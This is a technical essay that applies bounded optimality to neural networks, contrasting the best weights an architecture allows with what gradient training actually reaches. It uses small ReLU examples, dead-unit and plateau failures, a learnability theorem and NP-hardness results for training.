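# Bounded optimality in neural networks, and whether gradient training attains it

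## The best program a fixed network can run

Bounded optimality is a standard for agents with limited computing power. An agent meets it by running the best program its machine can run, even if a faster or larger machine could do better. Researchers in artificial intelligence developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s with hand-written programs in mind, but it carries over to neural networks fairly naturally. Engineers fix a network's wiring before training starts. Training then sets the weights, the adjustable numbers (billions in a large language model) on which the output depends. If we treat the wiring as the machine and the weights as the program, we can ask whether training found the best program for that machine or stopped at a worse one.

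### Optimal programs instead of optimal actions

The older standard, perfect rationality, requires an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, given its information. No real agent meets this standard outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. The economist Herbert Simon responded by studying bounded rationality, and he mostly looked at "satisficing" designs, in which an agent deliberates until it finds a solution above a preset level.

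In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, which dates from 1987, Horvitz (2013) sets a stronger standard than being good enough. A system has bounded optimality in his sense if it selects the available inference strategy with the highest value after deducting for the time and other resources used in computing. His example is a patient in intensive care with breathing trouble. One strategy estimates the probability of a condition more precisely in the long run, while a cruder one gives a usable estimate sooner. The slower strategy is better until the patient's oxygen becomes critical, after which the cruder one is better.

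*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposes choosing the best whole program for an agent, rather than the best way to deliberate about each decision. Choosing how to deliberate is itself a computation, often a harder one than the decision it serves. But a designer controls the program, and one program covers every decision the agent will face.

An agent function $f$ maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action, with no mention of how anything computes it. An architecture $M$ is a fixed interpreter: at each time step it takes a program $l$, an internal state and the latest percept, and returns a new internal state and an action. The programs that $M$ can run form a finite language $\mathcal{L}_M$. Running $l$ on $M$ produces some agent function, $\text{Agent}(l, M)$, and the functions obtainable this way are the feasible ones:

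$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{ f \mid \exists\, l \in \mathcal{L}_M,\ f = \text{Agent}(l, M) \}.$$

Feasibility is stricter than computability, since the action has to arrive at the right moment and not merely at some point. Finally, $V(l, M, E)$ is the utility of whatever history unfolds when $M$ runs $l$ in the environment $E$. For a set $\mathbf{E}$ of possible environments, $V$ is the average over the set, weighted by probability. The two standards now differ only in what the maximum ranges over:

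$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}), \qquad l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

The perfectly rational agent has $f_{\text{opt}}$, the best of all functions, whereas the bounded-optimal agent runs $l_{\text{opt}}$, the best program its machine can run. For example, in tournament chess on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, a program that searches every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves but lose on time. But the memory holds $2^{26}$ bits, so at most $2^{2^{26}}$ programs fit in it, and at least one of them must have the best expected score.

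A smaller example from the same paper shows how much $l_{\text{opt}}$ depends on the environment. A machine has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. With a deadline at 8 seconds, the best program runs the 7-second rule. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within 10 seconds, that rule has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule gives 0.25, as does running the 5-second rule alone.

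### Weights, layers and training

The simplest networks take a list of numbers, compute weighted sums of them, and pass each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The results, called hidden units, go into further weighted sums, and so on until the output.

A useful test case is PARITY, the function that says whether a string of bits holds an even or an odd number of ones. Flipping any single bit flips the answer, so no network can get it right while ignoring part of the input. For two bits, with 1 standing for odd, two hidden units suffice:

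$$N(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

This network returns 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. Its weights are the coefficients and the constants inside the units. With other weights, the same wiring would compute a different function.

Large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes layer by layer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector $\mathbf{x}_i$. Within a layer, an attention head multiplies every vector by three weight matrices to get a query $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$. It scores each pair of positions by $s_{i,j} = \mathbf{q}_i^\top \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the key vectors. For each position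 $i$, the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives positive shares that sum to one. The head's output at position $i$ is the sum of all positions' values, weighted by these shares and multiplied by a fourth matrix. The layer adds its heads' outputs to the original vectors, passes each resulting vector separately through a small ReLU network, and adds the network's output to that vector. The architecture fixes the number of layers, heads, vector entries and bits per number, while training sets the weights (the entries of the matrices), which don't change afterwards.

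Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is, such as the squared difference from the correct answer. Stochastic gradient descent starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and repeats one step many times. It draws a small batch of $B$ examples, works out how fast the average loss on the batch would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

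$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell\big(N_{\theta_t}(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\ell$ the loss and $N_\theta$ the function that the network computes with weights $\theta$. Each step uses only the slope at the current weights, so the procedure has no view of distant settings that might be better.

### From programs to weights

The idea that a network's weights are its program is old. *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2012) treated the weights of the connections in use as defining the network's program. The other terms in bounded optimality can be translated to neural networks one by one.

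| Agent on a machine | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Architecture $M$ | The forward pass: fixed depth, width, layer types and numerical precision |
| Program $l$ | Weight vector $\theta$ |
| $\text{Feasible}(M)$ | Feasible set: all functions that some weight setting computes |
| Environment $\mathbf{E}$ | Distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs $x$ and targets $y$ |
| Utility | Minus the expected loss |
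| Perfectly rational agent | Bayes-optimal predictor, the best given $\mathcal{D}$ with no limit on computation |
| Bounded-optimal program | Bounded-optimal weights $\theta^*$ |

In a formula,

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta), \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(N_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

$L$ is the population loss, which *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) describes as the objective one would minimise if one knew the data distribution exactly.

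This translation loses part of the original framework. Russell and Subramanian let an agent's actions change what it perceives next, whereas a network's predictions do not change a fixed data distribution. They also let an agent lose value by answering late. A network does the same amount of work on every input of a given length, so time pressure becomes a limit on depth. A language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering gets around part of that limit, so the number of steps it may write has to count as part of the machine.

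To see the bounded-optimal weights and the Bayes-optimal predictor come apart, shrink the two-bit PARITY network to one hidden unit plus an adjustable constant. Let the four inputs be equally likely and the loss be the squared error. The Bayes-optimal predictor is PARITY itself, with loss zero, but one ReLU unit cannot compute it. The best it can do is a loss of 1/6, which for example

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

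achieves. This function returns 1 on the input 10, correctly, and 1/3 on the other three. Those errors come from the architecture alone, and better training could not remove them.

### A best setting may not exist

Russell and Subramanian could assume that a best program exists because a finite list of programs always has a best member. A network's weights are usually treated as real numbers, so the loss can keep falling as the weights grow without ever reaching its lower limit, in which case no set of weights is best.

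A step function is the easiest case. Suppose the target is 0 up to some point $x^*$ between 0 and 1, and 1 beyond it. Two ReLU units can build a ramp of slope $n$,

$$n\,\text{ReLU}(x - x^*) - n\,\text{ReLU}(x - x^* - 1/n),$$

which differs from the step only on an interval of length $1/n$. With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $n$ large enough for the ramp to fit, the squared loss is $1/(3n)$. It tends to zero as $n$ grows, but no finite weights reach zero, since a ReLU network is continuous and a step is not. Jentzen and Riekert (2021), in *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses for gradient descent*, use a target of this kind to show why their own existence theorem needs a continuity condition.

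Even when the target is smooth, there may be no best set of weights. *SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with smooth activation functions, such as the GELU used in the language model GPT-3, and polynomial targets of degree two or more. Far from the origin, the network's output grows at most linearly and the polynomial grows faster, so the network can never match it exactly. With enough data, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no weights reach it. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then sends the weights to infinity from any start whose loss is close enough to zero. The proof does not cover stochastic gradient descent, but in the paper's experiments the weights grew as the loss fell, including on images of handwritten digits.

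Whether a ReLU network has a best set of weights depends on its depth. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, prove that a broad class of objectives attains its minimum when the network has one hidden layer. This can fail with two hidden layers of widths four and six. They construct a target, itself a larger ReLU network, for which a loss that penalises errors in both values and slopes can be made arbitrarily close to zero, but every sequence of weights that drives the loss to zero diverges.

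One fix is to confine the weights to a closed, bounded range. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) shows that this makes a substantial difference. Another fix is to add a penalty on large weights to the loss. Real computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so $P$ weights of $b$ bits allow at most $2^{bP}$ programs, and a best one exists, just as it does for the chess computer. Some of its weights may be as large as the number format permits.

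Another reason to count numerical precision as part of the architecture is that it changes which functions are feasible. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer of fixed depth with a constant number of bits recognises only languages in the class AC⁰, which shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can recognise. By a classical theorem, PARITY over strings of every length is outside that class. If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input length, the bound loosens to TC⁰, which adds majority gates and contains PARITY.

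### Many settings compute one function

Even where a best setting exists, it is never unique. Swapping the two hidden units of the PARITY network, along with their weights, leaves the output the same. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the number of such reorderings as the product of the factorials of the layer widths, which is 3,628,800 for a single layer of ten units. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weight coming out also leaves the output the same. Attention allows an even larger set of changes, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, because any invertible change to the query matrix leaves the scores the same if a change to the key matrix undoes it.

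Someone who wants to know how a network works can mostly live with these symmetries, since they relabel or rescale the parts of one mechanism. The harder trouble is that different mechanisms can tie. Two-bit PARITY has another solution with two hidden units,

$$N'(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

The earlier network counts the ones. This one checks whether the bits differ, and no reordering or rescaling turns either into the other. Their hidden units even sort the inputs differently: the counting network gives 01 and 10 the same hidden values, while the comparing network gives 00 and 11 the same. Both have loss zero, so both are bounded-optimal. (They do disagree elsewhere: on the input (½, ½) the first returns 1 and the second 0. But that input never occurs in the data.)

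So the optimum determines behaviour on the data, but how much of the mechanism follows from that behaviour depends on further assumptions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that models with the same behaviour have final-layer representations that match up to an invertible affine map, but only under nondegeneracy conditions, which the two small networks above evidently do not meet. The result also covers only the last layer and does not determine how the earlier layers compute it.

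### Best for which loss, on which data

Which function is best for the one-unit network on PARITY depends on how the task is stated. If all inputs are equally likely, four functions tie for the lowest mean squared error, 1/6. Each is exactly right on one input, off by 1/3 on two others and off by 2/3 on the last. They differ in which input they get right, so optimality does not determine which of them the network computes.

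With absolute error instead of squared error, the function that returned 1/3 on three inputs has an average loss of 1/3. Plain $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which returns 0 on those inputs, does better, with an average loss of 1/4. If we keep squared error but remove the input 10 from the data, one unit is enough for a loss of zero, because $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ gives the right answer on the three remaining inputs.

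Developers usually train a large language model first to predict text and then on other objectives, such as human ratings of its answers. The weights that are best for one objective may not be best for the next, so a claim that a model is bounded-optimal is incomplete without the loss and the distribution.

### What the notion offers to people who explain networks

Explaining a trained network by inspecting its weights is slow, because nothing marks what each weight does. Bounded optimality suggests a shortcut, which is to work out what the best program for the task and architecture does. If training reliably attains the best weights, this predicts the network's behaviour without inspecting them. If only one mechanism attains the optimum, apart from relabelling and rescaling, the mechanism can be predicted too. Psychologists reason about people in a similar way, called resource-rational analysis.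 Russell and Subramanian proved that, for their simple machines, a learner can come close to $l_{\text{opt}}$.

The shortcut depends on the premise about training. For the one-unit network, the predicted output is right on one input, off by 1/3 on two and off by 2/3 on the last. But if the random starting weights make the hidden unit output zero on all four inputs, small changes to the unit's weights don't affect the network's output. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and training never changes them. Gradient descent can adjust only the constant, which settles at 1/2, so the network outputs 1/2 for every input, with a loss of 1/4.

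## How a trained network can fall short of the best weights

The stuck PARITY network's loss of 1/4, against zero for the Bayes-optimal predictor, has two sources. The architecture accounts for 1/6, the lowest loss it allows, and training for the remaining 1/12. The same subtraction works for any network. If training returns the weights $\theta_T$, and $L_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor, then

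$$L(\theta_T) - L_{\text{Bayes}} = \underbrace{L(\theta^*) - L_{\text{Bayes}}}_{\text{capacity gap}} + \underbrace{L(\theta_T) - L(\theta^*)}_{\text{training gap}}.$$

If no setting of the weights is best, $L(\theta^*)$ stands for the lowest value the loss can approach. Neither gap can be negative. A bounded-optimal network may have a capacity gap of any size, but its training gap is zero.

### Too few examples, or too little optimization

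A training procedure has no access to the population loss. It works with the average loss on $n$ training examples, and the weights $\hat\theta_n$ that minimise this average are generally not the bounded-optimal ones. Bottou and Bousquet (2008), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, therefore split what is here called the training gap in two:

$$L(\theta_T) - L(\theta^*) = \underbrace{L(\hat\theta_n) - L(\theta^*)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{L(\theta_T) - L(\hat\theta_n)}_{\text{optimization error}}.$$

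Some optimization error can be worth accepting. To get within $\rho$ of the lowest training loss, gradient descent on all $n$ examples at once needs a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\rho)$. Stochastic gradient descent with one example per step needs far more, a number proportional to $1/\rho$, but each step takes only $1/n$ as much computation. When computing time is the limit and examples are plentiful, stochastic gradient descent reaches a lower population loss even though it is the worse optimizer. The formulas that researchers fit to the losses of large language models similarly have separate terms for model size and data.

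The rates in the paper assume that outputs are linear in the weights and that the loss is convex, so the loss has a single minimum and optimization error always shrinks with more training time. Neither result is guaranteed for a neural network. Bottou and Bousquet also assume that $\hat\theta_n$ is unique, but a large network often has many weight settings that fit the training examples equally well and give different outputs on other inputs. The split between estimation error and optimization error then depends on which setting we call $\hat\theta_n$, although the training gap does not.

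### One unit, two weights

In a small enough network, we can follow training from start to finish. Take

$$f(x) = a\,\text{ReLU}(wx),$$

with inputs $1$ and $-1$ equally likely, a target that is always 1, and squared error. The constant 1 is a perfect prediction, so the Bayes loss is zero. The network can't produce it. Whatever the sign of $w$, the unit is off for one of the two inputs and outputs 0 there, while on the other input the output is $a|w|$. Hence

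$$L(a, w) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(1 - a|w|)^2.$$

The lowest value is ½, and any weights with $a|w| = 1$ attain it. The capacity gap is ½.

Now train by gradient flow. For positive $w$ (negative $w$ is the mirror image), the weights move according to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - aw)\,w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = (1 - aw)\,a.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2a$ and the second by $2w$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $a^2$ and $w^2$ change at the same rate and $a^2 - w^2$ stays constant. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) uses a case of the same law for every hidden unit of a wider network.

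If training starts at $a = -0.5$, $w = 1$, then $w^2 - a^2$ stays at 0.75, so $w$ can never fall below $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. At first $1 - aw = 1.5$, so $a$ rises and $w$ falls until $a$ crosses zero, when $w$ is about 0.87. Both weights then grow until $aw = 1$, at about $a = 0.83$ and $w = 1.20$, where the loss is ½ and the weights are bounded-optimal.

If training starts instead at $a = -1$, $w = 0.5$, then $a^2 - w^2$ is always 0.75. This time $a$ cannot reach zero and stays at or below $-0.87$, so $w$ falls at a speed of at least 0.87 and hits zero before $t = 0.6$. The unit then outputs 0 on both inputs, with a loss of 1. Small changes to the weights do not help, because as long as $a$ is negative, any nonzero $w$ makes one of the outputs negative and pushes the loss above 1. Training has therefore reached a bad local minimum, with a training gap of ½.

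Both starting points compute the same function, $-0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, and one is a rescaling of the other. Someone explaining a finished network can ignore such a rescaling, but it evidently affects the result of training.

A start gets stuck if $a$ is negative and $|a| > |w|$. If $a$ is positive, the flow goes straight to $a|w| = 1$. If $a$ and $w$ are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric about zero, a quarter of starts get stuck, because $a$ is negative half the time and, independently of its sign, $|a|$ is larger than $|w|$ half the time. Two normal distributions centered on zero give the same fraction if their variances are equal, but other pairs of distributions with equal variances may not. For normal starts with standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_w$, the probability of getting stuck is $\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\sigma_a/\sigma_w)$. This is about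 3% when $\sigma_a$ is a tenth of $\sigma_w$ and 47% when it is ten times $\sigma_w$.

The failure rate also depends on the task. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, analyse the same unit with the target $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and starts where $|a| = |w|$. Training succeeds only if both weights start positive, so it fails three times in four. These failures come from gradient descent and its starting points, because the architecture can express the target exactly. *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (2020) points out that another algorithm, Isotron, learns single-unit targets efficiently.

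### The reachable set

The reachable set is the set of weight settings that a training procedure returns with non-negligible probability. (With real-valued weights, any exact setting has probability zero, so the relevant probability is that of returning a setting in a small neighbourhood around it.) The reachable set is usually much smaller than the set of all weight settings, and it depends on every part of the procedure.

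In the one-unit network, batch size can matter as much as the starting weights. Suppose gradient descent with a step size of ½ begins at the stuck start, $a = -1$ and $w = 0.5$. If every step averages over both inputs, the network gets stuck as it did under gradient flow. If every step uses one random input, the weights don't change until the input 1 is drawn, because the unit is off for $-1$. The slope on that single example is twice the average slope, and the step moves the weights to $a = -0.25$, $w = -1$. Now $|w|$ is larger than $|a|$, and small steps from there lead to a loss of ½.

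*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines the effective capacity of a learning algorithm, a concept closely related to the reachable set. A learning algorithm here is a model together with its training procedure, and its effective capacity is the set of functions it can return when trained on some dataset. Longer training and more hidden units both enlarge this set. The set is still large, since deep networks can fit random labels. Bounded optimality assumes a fixed data distribution, so the functions a procedure could return on other data are irrelevant to it.

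Different training runs on real data can have much in common. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one pass over its data from 100 random starts, reshuffling the data each time, and many examples came out consistently right or consistently wrong. When they replaced the inputs with noise, the differences between examples looked like chance. This is evidence only about early training, and runs that agree on the easy examples may still end with different losses.

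The optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, also matters. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimizer changes an architecture's effective expressivity, so comparing architectures only by what they can express may mislead. They describe recent work that divides training into a short early stage, when the weights jump between basins of the loss, and a much longer stage inside one basin. If that is right, the order of the data probably matters most near the beginning. In one of their experiments, a network with one hidden layer learned three scrambled versions of handwritten digits, one after another. From the same starting weights, training with the optimizer Shampoo produced lower-dimensional hidden representations than training with two common alternatives, and the network forgot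 less of the earlier versions. They offer their examples as something like thought experiments, and because the data changed during training, this experiment doesn't measure a training gap on one fixed task.

### Dead units in larger networks

Units that never switch on occur in networks of any size. According to Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, this rules out a general guarantee that training approaches the best possible loss. Their result covers fully connected networks of any depth and width whose activation function is flat over some range, as ReLU is. If the best prediction depends on the input at all, there is a positive probability that the loss stays above the architecture's lower limit throughout training. This holds for stochastic gradient descent and for Adam, the popular variant that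 adapts the step size for each weight. An entire layer may start out inactive, in which case the network outputs a constant and gradient updates never activate the layer.

The probability that some layer starts entirely inactive tends to one as network depth increases, but it may be tiny at ordinary sizes. If each unit in a layer of 100 had an independent 50% chance of starting inactive, the whole layer would start inactive with probability $2^{-100}$.

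A few dead units are much more likely than a dead layer. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2024) proves that networks with one hidden ReLU layer can attain the lowest loss only if no unit is dead, and that a unit dead at the start of training stays dead. For deeper networks, *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) shows that three dead units in the first layer are enough to prevent the network from attaining the lowest loss. So a trained network with many units will, with high probability, not be bounded-optimal in the strict sense. But a layer of 1,000 units with three dead ones can still do whatever the best layer of 997 can do, and the difference from the best layer of 1,000 may be too small to measure. These theorems establish that a training gap exists but not how large it is, which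 matters for predicting the network's behaviour.

### Plateaus, samples and substitute objectives

Training can also fail when no bad minimum is in the way. If the one-unit network starts at $a = -1$, $w = 1.1$ and trains with steps of size 0.001, its output on the active input rises to about a quarter within 2,000 steps, on its way to 1. From $a = -1$, $w = 1.000001$, the same rise takes about 13,500 steps, because both weights first shrink almost to zero, where the loss is nearly flat. The sum $a + |w|$ starts at one millionth and grows in proportion to its own size, so each tenfold reduction in its starting value adds about 2,300 steps. A run stopped after 10,000 steps would end with a loss within 0.001 of 1. Its loss curve would look much like that of a permanently stuck run, although a few thousand more steps would have brought it close to the optimum.

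To see the effect of limited data, suppose the input 1 occurs 60% of the time. The best weights now have positive $w$ and a population loss of 0.4, while the best weights with negative $w$ have a loss of 0.6. In a sample of three examples, $-1$ is in the majority 35% of the time. The weights that minimise the training loss then have negative $w$, which gives an estimation error of 0.2. With 101 examples, this happens only about 2% of the time. Gradient flow can happen to avoid this error because it never changes the sign of $w$. A run that starts with both weights positive ends with a population loss of 0.4 even when $-1$ is in the majority in the sample. Its optimization error is then $-0.2$, which cancels the estimation error.

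Finally, training may fully minimise an objective other than the loss. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, say $\lambda(a^2 + w^2)$. For a given output $p = a|w|$, the penalty is smallest when $a = |w|$, where it equals $2\lambda p$. With equally likely inputs, as before, minimising $\tfrac12(1-p)^2 + 2\lambda p$ gives $p = 1 - 2\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.1$, perfect optimisation gives an output of 0.8 and a loss of 0.52, which is 0.02 above the 0.5 that the wiring allows. More training can't remove this difference. Bottou and Bousquet would treat the penalty as choosing a smaller family of functions, which moves the 0.02 into the capacity gap. Here it counts towards the training gap because the wiring can reach the lower loss.

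### A theorem that assumes a good learner

Russell and Subramanian prove in Theorem 7 of their paper that a learner can come close to $l_{\text{opt}}$. The theorem concerns agents that run sequences of timed decision rules, like the three described earlier. A learning algorithm uses past episodes to pick one rule for each possible running time, and estimates the rule's quality (the expected utility of the action it recommends). A second algorithm arranges the learned rules into the sequence $l$ that looks best by these estimates.

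Suppose that each learned rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best rule with its running time, and that each estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the rule's true quality. Then

$$V(l) \ge V(l_{\text{opt}}) - (\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q),$$

where $V(l)$ is short for $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$.

For the proof, take the best program $l_{\text{opt}}$ and replace each of its rules by the learned rule with the same running time. Call the result $s$. The value of a sequence is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules, so $s$ is worth at most $\epsilon$ less than $l_{\text{opt}}$. The second algorithm may not choose $s$, because it ranks sequences by their estimated value $\hat V$, which can be off by $\epsilon_q$ in either direction. But it chose $l$, so $\hat V(l) \ge \hat V(s)$, and

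$$V(l) \ge \hat V(l) - \epsilon_q \ge \hat V(s) - \epsilon_q \ge V(s) - 2\epsilon_q \ge V(l_{\text{opt}}) - \epsilon - 2\epsilon_q.$$

In the earlier example with an uncertain deadline, the best program was worth 0.25. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\epsilon_q = 0.01$, the learned program would be worth at least 0.21.

If each rule misses its bound with probability at most $\delta$, and each estimate with probability at most $\delta_q$, the paper puts the probability of success above $1 - m(\delta + \delta_q)$, where $m$ is the number of rules in $l_{\text{opt}}$. (Strictly, the estimates have to be accurate for every rule that might be chosen, so the $\delta_q$ part should count all the learned rules.)

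The assumption about $\epsilon$ carries most of the weight. Russell and Subramanian require the language of rules to be agnostically learnable, a condition they take from Kearns, Schapire and Sellie. An algorithm must exist that, for any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ and whatever the environment, returns a rule within $\epsilon$ of the best in the language with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially with the complexity of the rules, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$, and for a practical method the computing time must be similarly limited. The learning is "agnostic" because it assumes nothing about what the correct rule looks like. Put weights in place of rules, and the condition becomes

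$$L(\theta_T) \le L(\theta^*) + \epsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1 - \delta,$$

which is to say that the training gap is at most $\epsilon$. Applied to a network, then, the theorem would assume the very thing in question.

Data alone is not the obstacle. Let the network have $P$ weights of $b$ bits and a loss between 0 and 1. A standard argument shows that

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\left(bP \ln 2 + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

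examples suffice for the setting with the lowest training loss to be within $\epsilon$ of the best. For 1,000 weights of 16 bits, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 2.2 million examples. But someone still has to find that setting among $2^{16{,}000}$.

*Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) describes a method that gets within a multiple of $\epsilon$ of the lowest training loss by making many random tries. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, it needs at least $40^{100}$ tries for a one-layer network, and a second layer multiplies the exponent by 101. Efficient methods have weaker guarantees. For a single ReLU unit, *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* (2020) cites a guarantee of a constant multiple of the best loss, plus $\epsilon$, and *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (2023) has a constant-factor guarantee for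 structured input distributions. Such guarantees are strong when the best loss is close to zero and weak otherwise. In the example with two weights, the stuck network's loss of 1 is twice the best loss, so it would satisfy a guarantee with a factor of two. The shortfall reflects more than missing proofs, since *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) presents cryptographic evidence that agnostic learning is hard even for one ReLU unit with normally distributed inputs.

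### What would count as evidence

Since $L(\theta^*)$ is rarely known, researchers have to bound the training gap. The loss of any weights $\theta'$ for the same architecture is an upper bound on the best achievable loss. If $L(\theta')$ is lower than the trained weights' loss $L(\theta_T)$, the training gap is at least $L(\theta_T) - L(\theta')$. The weights $\theta'$ can be written by hand or come from another training run, as long as the wiring, numerical precision and data distribution are the same.

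*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) trains networks to reproduce one fixed image by mapping each pixel's coordinates to a colour. With the same architecture and training setup, the optimizer Muon reached a lower final loss than Adam. The image is the whole task, so none of the error comes from finite data, and the difference in loss is a lower bound on Adam's optimization error after that many steps. How far Muon was from the best weights is unknown.

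Showing that training attained the optimum requires a lower bound on $L(\theta^*)$, and the Bayes loss is always one. If the trained loss is close to the Bayes loss, then $L(\theta^*)$, which lies between them, must be close to both. If it isn't, only an argument about the architecture can show whether training attained the optimum. This is the case for the one-unit network, whose best loss is ½ although the Bayes loss is zero. Agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that they reached the optimum. If every run of that network under gradient flow started with $a = -1$ and $w$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, all of them would finish at a loss of 1, twice the lowest loss the architecture allows.

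## Proofs that finding the best weights can be intractable

Even when a best setting of the weights exists, finding it can take too many steps for any algorithm to be practical. Computer scientists look at how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, and they count polynomial growth as tractable. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. "Do some weights get every training example right?" is usually in NP, because a computer can check a given set of weights by running the network on each example. An NP-complete question is among the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other question in the class. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists.

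### Three threshold units

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest showed that training is hard even for a network with two hidden units. Their network also has $d$ input bits and one output unit. Each unit outputs + if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and − otherwise. Deciding whether any weights fit a given list of labelled examples is NP-complete, even if the list is no longer than a fixed multiple of $d$.

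The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. The problem is to divide a set of elements into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within either group. Blum and Rivest use one input bit per element. They give the label − to each input with a single 1, and the label + to the all-zero input and to each input whose ones mark exactly the elements of a listed subset.

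If the output unit computes AND, both hidden units must accept the all-zero input, so their thresholds are negative. At least one of them must also reject each single-element input. Group 1 contains the elements that the first unit rejects, and group 2 contains the rest, which the second unit must reject. If a whole subset fell in one group, each of its elements would have a weight below the corresponding unit's negative threshold. The sum of those weights would also be below the threshold, so the unit would wrongly reject the subset's input. Weights that fit the examples therefore give a valid split.

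A valid split also gives weights that classify the examples correctly. With elements 1, 2, 3 and subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the groups {1, 3} and {2} form a valid split. The two corresponding hidden units have weights $(-1, 3, -1)$ and $(3, -1, 3)$, and both have a threshold of $-\tfrac12$. Both accept 000, 110 and 011. The first rejects 100 and 001, and the second rejects 010. Six more examples on three extra input bits rule out solutions in which the output unit computes something other than the AND of the hidden units.

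This is a worst-case result. Unless every problem in NP is tractable, each polynomial-time training algorithm fails on some training sets, and the proof builds candidates for these sets from hard puzzles. It doesn't establish whether training is hard on photographs or English text. The result also concerns how training time grows with the number of inputs to a three-unit network. For any one network with finite precision, someone could in principle try every setting of the weights.

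Blum and Rivest also describe a case where changing the network makes training tractable. If the output unit computes XOR instead, training is still NP-complete (with inputs that can take three values). But XOR depends only on the sign of the product of the two hidden units' sums, and that product is linear in the inputs and their pairwise products. A single threshold unit that receives those pairwise products as extra inputs can therefore fit anything the XOR network can, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. Someone who just wants a working classifier can use this unit instead, but it doesn't help with bounded optimality, because the unit with extra inputs is a different machine.

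### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Later work proved hardness for even smaller networks. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Goel, Klivans, Manurangsi and Reichman that training a single ReLU unit with no hidden layer is NP-hard. Froese and Hertrich proved NP-hardness for training networks with a fixed number of inputs. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that choosing the network's size is hard too, since finding the smallest network with two hidden layers that computes a given function is NP-hard even with one input.

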